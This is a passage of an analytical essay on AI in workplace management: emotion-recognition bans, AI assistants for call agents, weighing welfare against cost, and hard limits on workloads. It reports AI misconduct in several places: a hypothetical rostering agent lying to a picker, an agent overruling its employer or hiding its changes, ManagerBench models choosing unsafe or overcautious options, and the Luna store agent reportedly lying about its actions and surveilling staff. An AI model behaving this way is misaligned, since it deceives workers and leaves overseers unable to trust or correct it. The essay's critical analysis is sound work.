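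An exposure measure avoids much of this because it records the demands of the work rather than the worker's feelings. Call logs already show the time between calls and since the last break, so an employer can cap occupancy without analysing anyone's voice. The employer could also let agents press a button to take a few minutes after a bad call, without giving a reason. Neither method will catch everyone who is struggling, and the button won't help much if managers count how often each person presses it.

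### The European ban and California's AB 1883

Regulators objected to emotion inference at work before there was a law specifically against it. In the 2022 Budapest Bank case, Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank that used AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees on calls, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The authority gave particular weight to employees' subordinate position.

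Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, including characteristics of the face and voice. The act's preamble cites the weak scientific basis and limited reliability of such systems. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example that call centres may not use webcams and voice recognition to track employees' anger or other emotions.

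There is an exception for medical and safety purposes, but under European Commission guidelines it does not cover general wellbeing monitoring, such as detecting stress or burnout. The software that offers breaks based on an agent's voice would therefore probably be illegal, even if the employer means well. The rules are slightly looser for coaching, since the guidelines allow emotion tracking for personal training if the employer does not share the data with HR, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

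The ban also has large gaps. It does not cover inferring emotions from written text, so a firm may be able to transcribe a call and run sentiment analysis on the words. According to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*, it also doesn't stop a centre from tracking customers' anger by voice, as long as the system does not track employees' emotions at the same time. An employer might then mark an agent down because her customers sounded angry, which would restore much of the pressure without estimating her own feelings. The UK has no equivalent law, so the ban does not cover British staff at the Co-op or at the centres that Pannini and Benassi studied.

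California took a different approach in AB 1883, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect data from their nervous systems. It does not limit the ban to biometric data. The differences matter for a call centre:

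| Use | EU ban | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring an agent's anger from her voice | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Inferring it from a transcript | Not covered | Prohibited, on a plain reading |
| Detecting stress by voice to offer breaks | Probably prohibited | Depends on the safety clause |
| Checking whether an agent followed a script | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the safety clause, the section does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". The act does not define safety or require the employer to show that the tool is necessary. An employer could argue that a stress detector protects staff, and the courts may have to decide whether that is enough.

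Legislators also narrowed the bill before passing it. Earlier drafts covered inferences about religion and disability and expressly let employees sue, while the final version names the state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors as its enforcers. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) pointed out that the cost to an employer depends on what counts as one violation. For a centre with 200 agents who each take 60 calls a day, the maximum would be $100,000 if each employee counts as one violation, and $6 million a day if each call does. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

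### AI that helps agents

The best evidence that AI can improve call-centre work comes from tools that help agents talk to customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business software company and its subcontractors. The company gradually introduced a GPT-3-based assistant that read customer chats and suggested replies. Agents remained responsible for the conversation and could edit or ignore the suggestions.

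Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, and those with two months in the job did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't have the assistant. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Some of the improvement seems to have come from learning, because agents who had used the assistant still did better during outages than they had before getting it.

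Their experience of work improved too. Customers wrote more politely and were less likely to ask for a supervisor. Fewer agents left, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed. The attrition result is less certain than the productivity result because the company did not assign the tool at random. An agent quits only once, so the researchers could not compare the same person's resignations with and without the tool.

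In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of Alibaba's chat agents an assistant that drafts a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each conversation. Agents with access worked faster and received better ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often. Weaker agents gained most, which supports the earlier finding. The best fifth received worse ratings and had more customers return, apparently because using the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once. These results concern service rather than agents' health or resignations.

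These results do not show that automated scoring is good for workers, even though an assistant and a scoring system may both read every word. An agent can ignore an assistant's bad suggestion, but a scoring system reports to her manager, and a wrong score may reduce her pay. An employer could turn an assistant into a scoring system by grading agents on how often they accept its suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top agents followed more suggestions over time even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations, and a target for acceptance would push them to follow still more.

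Who benefits from assistance also depends on the staffing formula. Suppose the larger phone centre gained 15% in productivity entirely through shorter calls, which would now take about 157 seconds. The software would calculate that 93 agents could meet the target instead of 107. Each agent would handle more calls than before, with an average gap of about 11 seconds instead of 13. With the 85% cap, the centre would need 103 agents, still fewer than before it bought the assistant, and the gap would be about 29 seconds, more than double the original.

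## How much weight welfare should get, and who may set it

In the last call-centre example, the 85% cap requires ten extra agents and gives each agent about 18 more seconds between calls. Whether those seconds are worth ten salaries depends on how much weight the agents' rest deserves against the firm's costs, which no queueing formula can settle. Whether the staffing software may apply the cap without being asked is a separate question. Someone could think the firm is wrong to refuse the cap and still object to a program spending ten salaries on its own judgment.

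### A faster pace at the depot

Suppose new pacing software at the online grocer's depot would raise output by €600,000 a year, and the firm would pass on half of that as a €1,500 raise for each of the depot's 200 pickers. Injuries would rise from 10 a year to 14, and all four extra injuries would happen among the 20 pickers who have hurt a shoulder before. Each injury would cost the injured person €60,000 in treatment, lost earnings and pain. These numbers are invented, but Amazon's Soteria team did find that people with earlier injuries were more likely to get hurt again.

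| Who | Gain from the faster pace | Cost of extra injuries | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pickers with old injuries | €30,000 | €240,000 | −€210,000 |
| The other 180 pickers | €270,000 | €0 | +€270,000 |
| The firm | €300,000 | €0 | +€300,000 |
| Total | €600,000 | €240,000 | +€360,000 |

**Pricing the harm.** Someone who treats injury as a cost like any other would adopt the faster pace, because the €600,000 gain exceeds the €240,000 cost of the injuries. The answer changes only if an injury costs more than €150,000. Governments use this method to decide whether to build crash barriers, and its advantage is that anyone can see the number and dispute it.

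It can also favour different remedies from the ones people expect. Suppose 100 full-time Amazon pickers each handle 300 items an hour and cost $20 an hour. Slowing them to 290 items means paying for about 3.4% more labour, or $138,000 a year. By Core AI's most favourable estimate, this prevents 0.31 injuries a year, so it is worth doing only if an injury costs at least $445,000. Core AI's method mostly misses slow damage, so the true threshold may be lower. Job rotation, which halved strains in Amazon's pilot with no lasting loss of output, would be worth doing at almost any cost per injury.

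The method's weak point is how the price of an injury is set. A firm that counts only sick pay and cover might arrive at €15,000 per injury, and it profits from the low figure. If the price is instead based on what workers will accept, poor workers' injuries are priced lower, because someone behind on the rent will take a risk for less money. The total also doesn't show that 20 people lose a combined €210,000, and the method doesn't require those who gain to compensate them.

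**A firm can protect a floor and optimise above it.** Suppose the depot may have no more than six injuries per 100 pickers a year. It has five now and would have seven with the full speed-up, so the full speed-up isn't allowed. If injuries rise linearly with the pace, the firm can make half the speed-up, for 12 injuries and €300,000.

The moral argument for a floor is that an employer may not buy certain harms at any price. The practical argument is that a floor limits the damage if somebody has set the price too low. But a floor gives welfare no weight above the line. The depot could let injuries rise from 10 to 12 to gain one euro, but could not allow a thirteenth to gain a million. A floor on the average also does little for the 20 vulnerable pickers, who would suffer both extra injuries. A limit on each person's workload would protect them better.

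**Giving priority to the worst-off worker** is similar to a rule the philosopher John Rawls defended for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a single depot takes some care. Read literally, it supports the faster pace. At either pace, the worst-off person is an injured picker who has lost €60,000, but at the faster pace an injured picker has also had a €1,500 raise. The worst-off position has improved, even though four more people are in it.

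That can't be what most people mean by protecting the worst-off. A better version looks at each worker's prospects before anyone gets hurt. The faster pace gives each of the 20 vulnerable pickers an extra one-in-five chance of injury, with an expected cost of €12,000, in return for €1,500, so this version rules it out. But this version has the opposite fault, since it gives their losses a veto, and a trivial loss to one person would block a large gain for 180. A milder version gives their losses extra weight instead. The faster pace then fails if a euro lost by the 20 counts for more than about 2.7 euros gained by the others and the firm.

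### Consent, wages and employer power

**One option is to leave the weight to consent and wages.** Adam Smith observed in 1776 that disagreeable work tends to pay more, other things being equal. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential. If workers know the risks and can easily leave, a dangerous depot has to pay more than a safe one to keep its staff. It will make the work safer whenever that costs less than the extra pay, so no regulator or programmer has to choose a weight.

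This view is attractive partly because workers differ, and some would rather have the money. They can also put a price on conditions they can see, as Mas and Pallais's applicants did with short-notice schedules. In the depot, the extra risk averages two percentage points, or €1,200 a year per picker, and the raise is €1,500, so a picker who thinks she faces the average risk would accept.

Critics usually reply that employers have too much power for acceptance to mean much. They are partly right, because an employer with that power can pay a worker badly even while compensating her for a risk. Suppose a picker produces €20 worth of work an hour and the only other job in town pays €14. Several depots competing for her would push her wage towards €20, but a single depot can pay her just over €14. If a faster pace adds €1.50 an hour to her output and she wants €1 an hour for the added risk, the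 depot raises her pay by €1 and keeps the other 50 cents.

So market power mainly makes the whole package worse. Alone, it doesn't give the depot a reason to choose danger over safety, because a depot that can remove a risk cheaply still saves on the wage premium. The depot does have a reason when the risk is hidden from workers. Suppose a faster pace does a picker €1 of harm and adds only 50 cents to her output. If she believes the risk is a quarter of its real size, she will ask for 25 cents, and the depot will profit from the faster pace. More competition wouldn't correct this, since workers wouldn't recognise the improvement if a rival spent money on safety.

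The risk of strain injury is probably hidden from workers in most cases. Soteria and Core AI had Amazon's own records and still disagreed about pace, so a new picker cannot work out her own risk. In the example, the 20 vulnerable pickers accept the raise because nobody has told them that their added risk is ten times the average.

| Approach | Verdict on the faster pace | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
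| Price of €60,000 per injury | Adopt it | A price above €150,000 |
| Floor of six injuries per 100 | Adopt half of it | A different floor |
| Priority to those with the worst prospects | Reject it | Safer work for the 20 |
| Consent and wages | Adopt it if people stay | Telling the 20 their own risk |

The depot may do better than any of these options by moving the 20 to packing, with the same pay and raise, and speeding up everyone else. If packing is safe for them, that would keep about €540,000 of the gain and prevent the extra injuries. But the firm would need to know who had been hurt, and pickers may not want to tell an employer that scores them.

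None of the four approaches is good enough alone, but they can make up for one another's weaknesses. A floor makes most sense for serious or lasting injury, where setting the wrong weight does the most damage. Above the floor, a stated weight is better than the software's default of zero, provided someone checks which group bears the losses. Wages can reasonably compensate for conditions that workers see and understand before they sign, such as early starts.

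The firm should not set these weights alone, because it keeps half the gain and bears none of the injuries. A vote of the pickers would not be enough either, because if everyone voted according to the table, the faster pace would win by 180 to 20. The vulnerable group needs protection from both its colleagues and the employer, which is a good reason for the law to set a floor and for the employer and the workers' representatives to bargain above it.

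### The case for acting unasked

Suppose nobody has set a weight for welfare, and a manager tells a language-model agent to cover Saturday night as cheaply as possible. The cheapest roster requires calling back a picker who finished a double shift that morning, and the agent could persuade her by falsely saying that everyone else had refused. The manager hasn't forbidden calling her back or lying to her, but a decent human shift leader would do neither, and wouldn't think she was disobeying.

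In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's objective to a contract. Contracts between people are usually, perhaps always, incomplete, meaning that they don't specify the right behaviour in every possible situation. Law, custom and shared norms supply what the text leaves out. An AI system that has only the text lacks this support, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building systems that can connect an instruction to the surrounding norms as people do. They count others affected by the system, as well as its designer and user, among the people whose values matter.

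Under English law, employers have a duty to take reasonable care of their staff's safety, even if the employment contract doesn't mention it, and staff have to obey only lawful and reasonable orders. An AI agent acting for an employer has no reason to assume that its instructions give it more authority than the employer has.

This argument strongly supports only a fairly small set of terms. Courts generally imply terms that are necessary or that both sides would have taken for granted, not every term that would be kind. Legal rest periods and not lying to the picker qualify, but paying €10 more for a roster without a split shift probably doesn't.

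An AI system also has no open question to settle once the employer has decided. After Amazon dropped the trial of slower pods, a pacing agent that lengthened the gaps between pods anyway would have been overruling the company, however good the agent's reasons.

### The case against

An employer is accountable to courts, unions and inspectors for its rosters, while an AI supervisor is accountable to no one. Neither the firm nor the pickers chose the AI to decide how much the pickers' rest is worth.

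An AI system may also be wrong about what is good for the people it manages. Suppose a picker mentions a sore wrist and the agent, to help, takes her off the Saturday shift. She only wanted an aisle with lighter goods, and she loses €90 that she needed. Human managers make the same mistake, but one model may run rosters at thousands of sites and could repeat the mistake at all of them.

Unpredictability is another problem. If messages can sway the agent, pickers who write often and well will tend to get the better shifts, at the expense of colleagues who never complain or who write in a second language. A manager who sees staffing costs rise by 2% won't know whether demand changed or the agent has been generous to pickers, and nobody can correct the agent if it conceals what it is doing.

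*ManagerBench* (2025) offers some evidence on how well language models judge such cases. It simulates management decisions, including some in which pursuing the operational goal harms people and control cases in which only objects can be damaged. Most of the models handled the trade-off poorly. Their errors included choosing options that were unsafe for people and being so cautious that it interfered with the goal. Yet when the researchers asked directly how harmful an option was, the models' answers matched human judgments. The difficulty seems to be in weighing harm against a goal, which an AI supervisor would have to do without being prompted. The study tested 2025 models in written scenarios, and today's models may do better.

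### Tie-breaks, reports and refusals

An AI supervisor can give workers' welfare some weight without taking charge of it. The least contentious step is to pick the gentler of two schedules that are equally good for the employer. The employer loses nothing, and the software has to choose one of them anyway.

Exact ties are rare, though, when a program counts costs to the cent. A rule that treated rosters within 0.25% of the cheapest as tied would have avoided the split shift that saved the depot €10. But that tolerance gives welfare some weight against cost, so the employer has to agree to it. Somebody also has to decide which roster counts as gentler, since giving one picker a day off can mean giving another a long shift.

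Reporting harm goes further and still leaves the decision to the manager. The agent issues the roster and tells the manager that four people will have worked six nights in a row. After that, the manager can't claim not to have known, and there is a dated record. But the manager may still choose to do nothing, as Amazon's leadership did when Soteria asked it to keep discipline paused. Managers will also stop reading the reports if the agent includes every mild inconvenience.

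An agent is right to refuse an order that is clearly dangerous, such as sending pickers back into a cold store while the gas alarm is sounding. The implied terms are clearest in such cases, and the agent is least likely to have misjudged what people want. In doubtful cases, refusing can also harm people. If the agent won't issue the roster at five o'clock, three people may turn up at six to do the work of eight. So it should refuse only the dangerous part, say openly that it is doing so, and get a person to take over.

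Without instructions, an AI supervisor may therefore rely on law and ordinary decency, choose the gentler of two otherwise equal options, and raise concerns. It needs permission to trade a meaningful amount of the firm's output for workers' comfort.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The companies that build these models have published views on this, mainly with users in mind. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec now has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

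Two of the other values are relevant to people in a picker's position. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes considering the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. That is close to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's idea of implied terms.

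OpenAI is much less willing to let a model act on its own view of what people need. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should raise overlooked consequences, help the person think, and then leave the decision to them. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers, the businesses that build on its models. In March 2026 OpenAI had already described benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

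How firmly this protects a picker depends on which rules an employer can override. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz points out that controlling side effects used to be a rule nobody could override and is now a default that users can change. He cites an AI model's assessment that this makes no practical difference, but still regrets the change. He also finds that OpenAI's explanation of what the fixed rules are for puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and obeying the law, although most of the key elements remain.

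The earlier, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* justified giving developers broad latitude partly on the grounds that those who imposed overly restrictive rules would lose users to rivals. This is the argument from consent again, and it is weaker for pickers than for chatbot users because a picker would have to change jobs to get away from the depot's software, while a user can try another chatbot the same evening.

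*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes between principals, whose instructions Claude should act on, and other people, whose interests it should still give weight to. The principals are Anthropic, operators (businesses that deploy the model) and users. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats an employer, and follow instructions that have a plausible business reason unless they involve illegality or serious harm to others. The constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want "but won't violate safety codes that protect others".

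A picker's role under these rules depends on how she comes into contact with the system. If she only appears in the rostering table, she is a third party. If she messages the agent to ask for a shift swap, she is arguably a user, because the constitution assigns roles by what people do in a conversation. Users have firmer protections, so she may be better protected than a colleague who never messages the agent. An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests, have it demean them or use it to collect their data illegally.

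In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is told to do. The harms that come from omitted welfare mostly fall under the higher standard, since nobody told the system to assign a split shift. They also treat harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm it helps a person cause, so an agent that sends rosters straight to staff should be more careful than one that drafts them for a manager.

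The constitution lists factors that should affect how much weight a harm gets, including its likelihood, severity and reversibility, how many people it reaches, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are, but it gives no numbers. Its absolute prohibitions cover such things as weapons of mass destruction and attacks on power grids. None concerns working conditions, so Claude has to use its judgment about a punishing pick rate. If Claude won't do part of a task, it should say so rather than quietly hand over something worse, which means it shouldn't secretly make rosters gentler than it was asked to.

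Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, criticise Anthropic for leaving its ethical terms undefined and recommend basing them on human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration recognises a right to rest and to reasonable limits on working hours. That would give an AI supervisor a firmer starting point, though it would still have to decide what limits are reasonable on a Saturday night at the depot.

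Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as described. The documents are evidence of what the developers intend. They don't affect a conventional rostering optimiser, which can't process text.

### Trials of AI managers

There is very little published evidence on how language-model agents treat the people they manage. The best-known case is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where Andon Labs put an agent named Luna in charge. According to AI Directory, Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received a company credit card, a phone, email, internet access and the security camera feed. It chose the stock, prices and opening hours, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers.

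The basic terms for Luna's staff seem to have been decent. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protection. People at Andon Labs made those promises, so they show little about how Luna would have treated staff without those promises. At a café that Andon Labs also runs with AI agents, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held the interviews and made the job offer.

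Other parts of Luna's record are worse. AI Directory reports that Luna did not tell job applicants it was an AI. That seems to conflict with the constitution, under which Claude should never deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human, though someone could dispute whether a job applicant is a user. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions in San Francisco* (2026), adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop, surveilled employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake. An AI wrote that summary, and it doesn't make clear how much Luna watched the staff or how it used what it saw.

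Luna has also recommended dismissing a worker. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Andon Labs asked Luna to check the worker's attendance against the shop's policies. Luna first suggested a formal warning, then recommended dismissal after further guidance from the company. Human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs' co-founder suggested that a human supervisor might have acted sooner.

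The episode shows how hard it is to say who decided. Fortune reports that the co-founder describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, yet here people requested the review, gave the guidance that came before the harsher recommendation, and approved the result. One case can't establish that the software was more lenient than the people, and the shop's policies may have called for dismissal all along.

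None of these accounts compares Luna's staff with workers under a human manager, or reports the staff's stress, hours or injuries over time. Andon Labs calls the shop an experiment and doesn't expect it to make money. Luna has therefore faced little pressure to cut costs, and that pressure would test how much weight an AI supervisor gives to the people it directs.

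## Hard limits on what the system may ask of workers

An employer that doesn't want to depend on an AI supervisor's judgment can block some plans automatically, for instance by having the rostering tool reject any schedule with more than five night shifts in a row. Employers and governments have tried such limits on schedules and driving hours, and Amazon nearly tried one on warehouse picking, so there is some evidence on when they help.

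### Shadow prices

An optimiser with a hard constraint solves a problem of this form:

maximise V(n), subject to n ≤ L

Here n is a worker's exposure, such as the number of items she picks in a shift, V(n) is what the firm earns from it, and L is the limit. Suppose the firm's margin per picker at the grocery depot is V(n) = 0.10n − 0.00002n² euros a shift. Each extra pick then adds less than the one before, because people in a hurry make more mistakes. (The figures are invented.)

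| Limit on picks per shift | Picks the software chooses | Margin per shift | Shadow price per pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | €125.00 | – |
| 2,600 | 2,500 | €125.00 | 0 |
| 2,400 | 2,400 | €124.80 | 0.4 cents |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | €120.00 | 2 cents |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | €105.00 | 4 cents |

The shadow price is how much the objective would improve if the firm loosened the limit by one unit. Here it equals 0.10 − 0.00004L, where L is the limit, so with a limit of 2,000, allowing one more pick would earn the firm about two cents. A limit of 2,600 has a shadow price of zero and protects nobody, because the software stops at 2,500 anyway.

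A limit of 2,000 removes a fifth of the picks but only 4% of the margin, because the least valuable picks are cut first. In a depot where every pick is worth the same, removing a fifth of the picks would remove a fifth of the margin.

An employer can use the shadow price to decide what safer equipment is worth. If better shelving made 2,100 picks as safe as 2,000 are now, it would earn the depot €1.80 per picker per shift. The higher the price, the more tempting it is to get round the limit. The price doesn't measure harm, but whoever sets the limit at 2,000 is in effect valuing the harm from each further pick at about two cents. By the cost-benefit method of the previous section, the limit is too loose if each of those picks does the picker five cents' worth of harm, and too strict if it does half a cent's worth.

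### Limits and penalties

The depot could instead subtract a penalty from the objective for every pick above 2,000. With a penalty of one cent, the software would go up to 2,250 picks. With two cents it would stay at 2,000, so on an ordinary day the penalty works as well as the hard limit.

In December, when each pick is worth twice as much, the software with the two-cent penalty goes to 2,250, while the hard limit stays at 2,000 and its shadow price rises to four cents. A penalty therefore allows more work in the busy weeks, when pickers are already most tired. The firm could pay the penalty to the worker. This flexibility is useful when one long shift does little harm and a missed delivery is very costly, but it makes a penalty a poor way to prevent injuries that don't heal.

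A legal limit with a small fine also works as a penalty rather than a hard limit, because companies can pay the fine instead of complying. *Discovering and Explaining Driver Behaviour under HoS Regulations* (Vellido, Fdez-Olivares and Pérez, 2023) says that transport companies have grown used to paying sanctions for breaking drivers' hours rules instead of preventing breaches. In American warehouses, the maximum federal penalty is just over $16,000 for each serious violation. The Senate HELP Committee counted more than 50 violations in citations to Amazon over two years, with proposed penalties totaling less than $300,000.

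A firm can make a legal limit a hard constraint by building it into its planning software. *Rollout-Based Charging Strategy for Electric Trucks with Hours-of-Service Regulations* (2023) does this for route planning, in simulations on the Swedish road network. Its planner chooses where a truck should charge and where the driver should rest, within the legal limits on hours. A driver can rest while the truck charges, so planning the two together can reduce the time lost to obeying the limits.

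Hard limits can also leave the software with no possible plan. If three of the depot's eight pickers are ill, the other five may be unable to fill tonight's orders on time while each staying under 2,000 picks. The firm needs to decide beforehand that it will delay deliveries rather than exceed the limit. Otherwise the program reports an error at five o'clock, and a manager with angry customers switches off the limit.

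### Amazon's Project Elderwand

Around 2021, Amazon's Project Elderwand proposed a hard limit for pickers in robotic warehouses. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the team studied how repeated picking strains the lower back and recommended a maximum of between 1,690 and 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift. The higher figure is about 216 picks an hour, excluding two half-hour breaks. Pickers were averaging 2,398 a shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000.

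Amazon already had a program, Mind & Body Moments, that paused the screen at many stations for 30 seconds every hour and suggested stretching or breathing exercises. Elderwand's team wanted to use it to enforce the cap. If a picker was working too fast to stay under the cap, the screen would stop assigning items and tell her to take a break.

The breaks would have had to be much longer than the existing ones. At the average pace, a picker reaches the cap of 1,940 items after about seven and a quarter hours of work. To keep to the cap, the picker would have to stop picking for about 103 minutes of the shift, whereas 30 seconds an hour adds up to less than five minutes.

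The team warned that launching at 25 sites at once could have "a huge operational impact", and recommended a smaller "pre-pilot". They would judge the pre-pilot by how much it disrupted operations and by any negative effect on workers or customers. The team acknowledged that the sample would be too small to show whether the cap reduced injuries.

An Amazon witness in the Washington State case later testified that the tool had failed for technical reasons. Because of how it sampled pickers' work, it "was not able to enforce the upper limits". In its published reply to the committee, Amazon describes the project as a pilot to test whether forced breaks slowed the work and affected musculoskeletal disorders, and says "the intervention was ineffective".

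At most, this is true of the software. If the tool never held anyone to 1,940 picks, the pre-pilot can't show whether 1,940 picks are safer than 2,398. Enforcement also looks solvable, since Amazon records every scan and could have added a counter to the program that assigns items. The company told the committee that it chose other ways to reduce ergonomic risk. It kept the 30-second pop-ups, although it acknowledged in an internal document that they had not been shown to reduce musculoskeletal disorders.

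### What the cap might have achieved

Elderwand's team estimated that the cap would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. The cap would also reduce picks by 19.1%, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the team seems to have assumed that risk is proportional to picks.

That assumption doesn't fit the study's other main result, that each extra 100 picks in a shift raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by only 3% to 4%.

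The two results could both be right if the study's figures were in percentage points. The cap would then lower the risk by 3.2 to 4.1 points, which is 19.1% of a starting risk of 17% to 22%. But that starting risk is two to three times Amazon's recordable injury rate at the time, so the study would have to be counting unrecorded injuries or a period longer than a year. The document has at least one other error. It gives 19.1% as the amount by which the average exceeded the upper limit, but 2,398 is 23.6% above 1,940.

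The size of the effect matters because someone has to pick the remaining items. To fill the same orders under the cap, Amazon would need 23.6% more picking shifts. If the risk per shift fell by 19.1%, the total number of injuries would stay the same (0.809 × 1.236 = 1.00), spread over more people. If it fell by 3% to 4%, the total would rise by almost a fifth. The cap would reduce the total only if risk climbs steeply somewhere above 1,940 picks. The study reported a shallow slope, although the idea of a safe limit suggests a steep rise.

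A cap would still make individual pickers safer, which is a good reason to have one even if the total doesn't change. Job rotation may be a better way to limit each person's picks, because workers swap between existing jobs and the warehouse needs no extra shifts. Earlier research mentioned in the paper on Amazon's rotation pilot suggested a limit of 1,900 picks, but Amazon chose to limit the time each person spent picking instead. At the average pace, a picker who spends a quarter of her shift on another job makes about 1,800 picks, which is below Elderwand's cap.

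### A limit that made room for more speed

Project Soteria, Amazon's earlier study of injuries, used a limit to work out how much faster workers could go. After leadership rejected its first proposals in 2020, the team calculated a "maximum achievable rate" for pickers, meaning the fastest pace that would not increase the likelihood of injury. That rate was 341 items an hour, up from 282.

To offset the extra speed, Amazon would have had to increase unpaid time off by more than 600% and staffing by 26%, to its full complement. The calculation also included many more disciplinary write-ups, even though the same report had found that receiving write-ups was associated with a higher risk of injury. The committee saw no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

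This is the same kind of problem as the depot's, except that the limit is on injuries. More time off makes picking safer. A firm can then have fewer injuries at 282 items an hour, or the same number at 341. A limit set at the current injury rate becomes a target, because the optimiser can use all of the improvement to raise the pace. An employer that wants to keep some of the improvement for its workers has to tighten the limit as the work gets safer, or limit the pace as well.

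Soteria's 341 items an hour is also 58% above Elderwand's 216, for the same job at the same company. The choice of what to limit made more difference than any later refinement could have. Soteria held the average likelihood of injury constant, while Elderwand started from the strain a person's back can tolerate.

### Stable schedules at Gap

In the depot example, a limit can never raise the firm's margin, because the software could have chosen the same plan without it. But real scheduling software may be minimising the wrong costs, and then a limit can help the firm too. A randomised experiment at the clothing retailer Gap offers some evidence of this.

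In October 2015, Gap introduced two limits at all its US stores. Managers had to publish schedules two weeks ahead, and could no longer use on-call shifts, which they might cancel a few hours before the start. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, then tested five further practices in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. From November 2015 to August 2016, 19 randomly chosen stores did the following, and nine served as controls:

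- Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager.
- Managers tried to keep the start and end times of shifts the same across the week.
- They also tried to give each person the same shifts every week.
- A core group of part-timers got a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week.
- Some stores received extra staff at times when their data suggested that this would increase sales.

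Median sales rose by 7% compared with the control stores, and sales per hour of labour rose by 5%. The researchers estimated that the additional staff cost $31,200 and the extra revenue was $2.9 million, though revenue is not profit and they did not count managers' time. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* summarises a later journal article that reports a smaller rise in sales, of 3.3%, and a 1.8% fall in labour. The article attributes these changes to greater effort and less lateness.

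The experiment doesn't measure the effect of the two limits, because the control stores had them too. It does show they were workable. Stores published nearly 90% of schedules at least two weeks ahead, although Gap reduced the notice to ten days when the study ended.

Managers could make schedules steadier because customers caused less of the instability than retailers assume. Only 30% of the weekly variation in payroll hours followed changes in the number of shoppers. Store managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed promotions and deliveries at short notice and sent executives on visits that took many hours to prepare for. One store expected a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. The scheduling software also did not count what it cost the firm to lose experienced staff or the hours managers spent rewriting its schedules.

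The stores seem to have gained more than their workers did. In *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report*, Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2019) found that sleep quality improved by 6% to 8%, with few other average effects on health or wellbeing. They suggest this may be because schedules became only modestly more stable. Staff also worked about an hour less than scheduled in weeks when they used the swapping app, so some of them gave up pay for more control over their schedules.

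Some of the burden moved to the managers. One described being unable to ask staff to come in at 2 a.m. and doing the work alone instead.

### Truck drivers' hours

US law generally limits truck drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day. Many drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which are easy to falsify. On 18 December 2017, the government began to require electronic logging devices in nearly all trucks, which made violations harder to hide without changing the limit.

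Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied the effects of the mandate. Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The study used eight of these carriers as a control group for smaller firms, which mostly waited until they had to comply. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018.

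The devices made drivers obey the hours limit more often. Among carriers with a single truck, violations of the limit fell by 43%, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. But violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, rose by 26%. Crashes at the small firms did not fall relative to the large ones and may have increased. The Department of Transportation had expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

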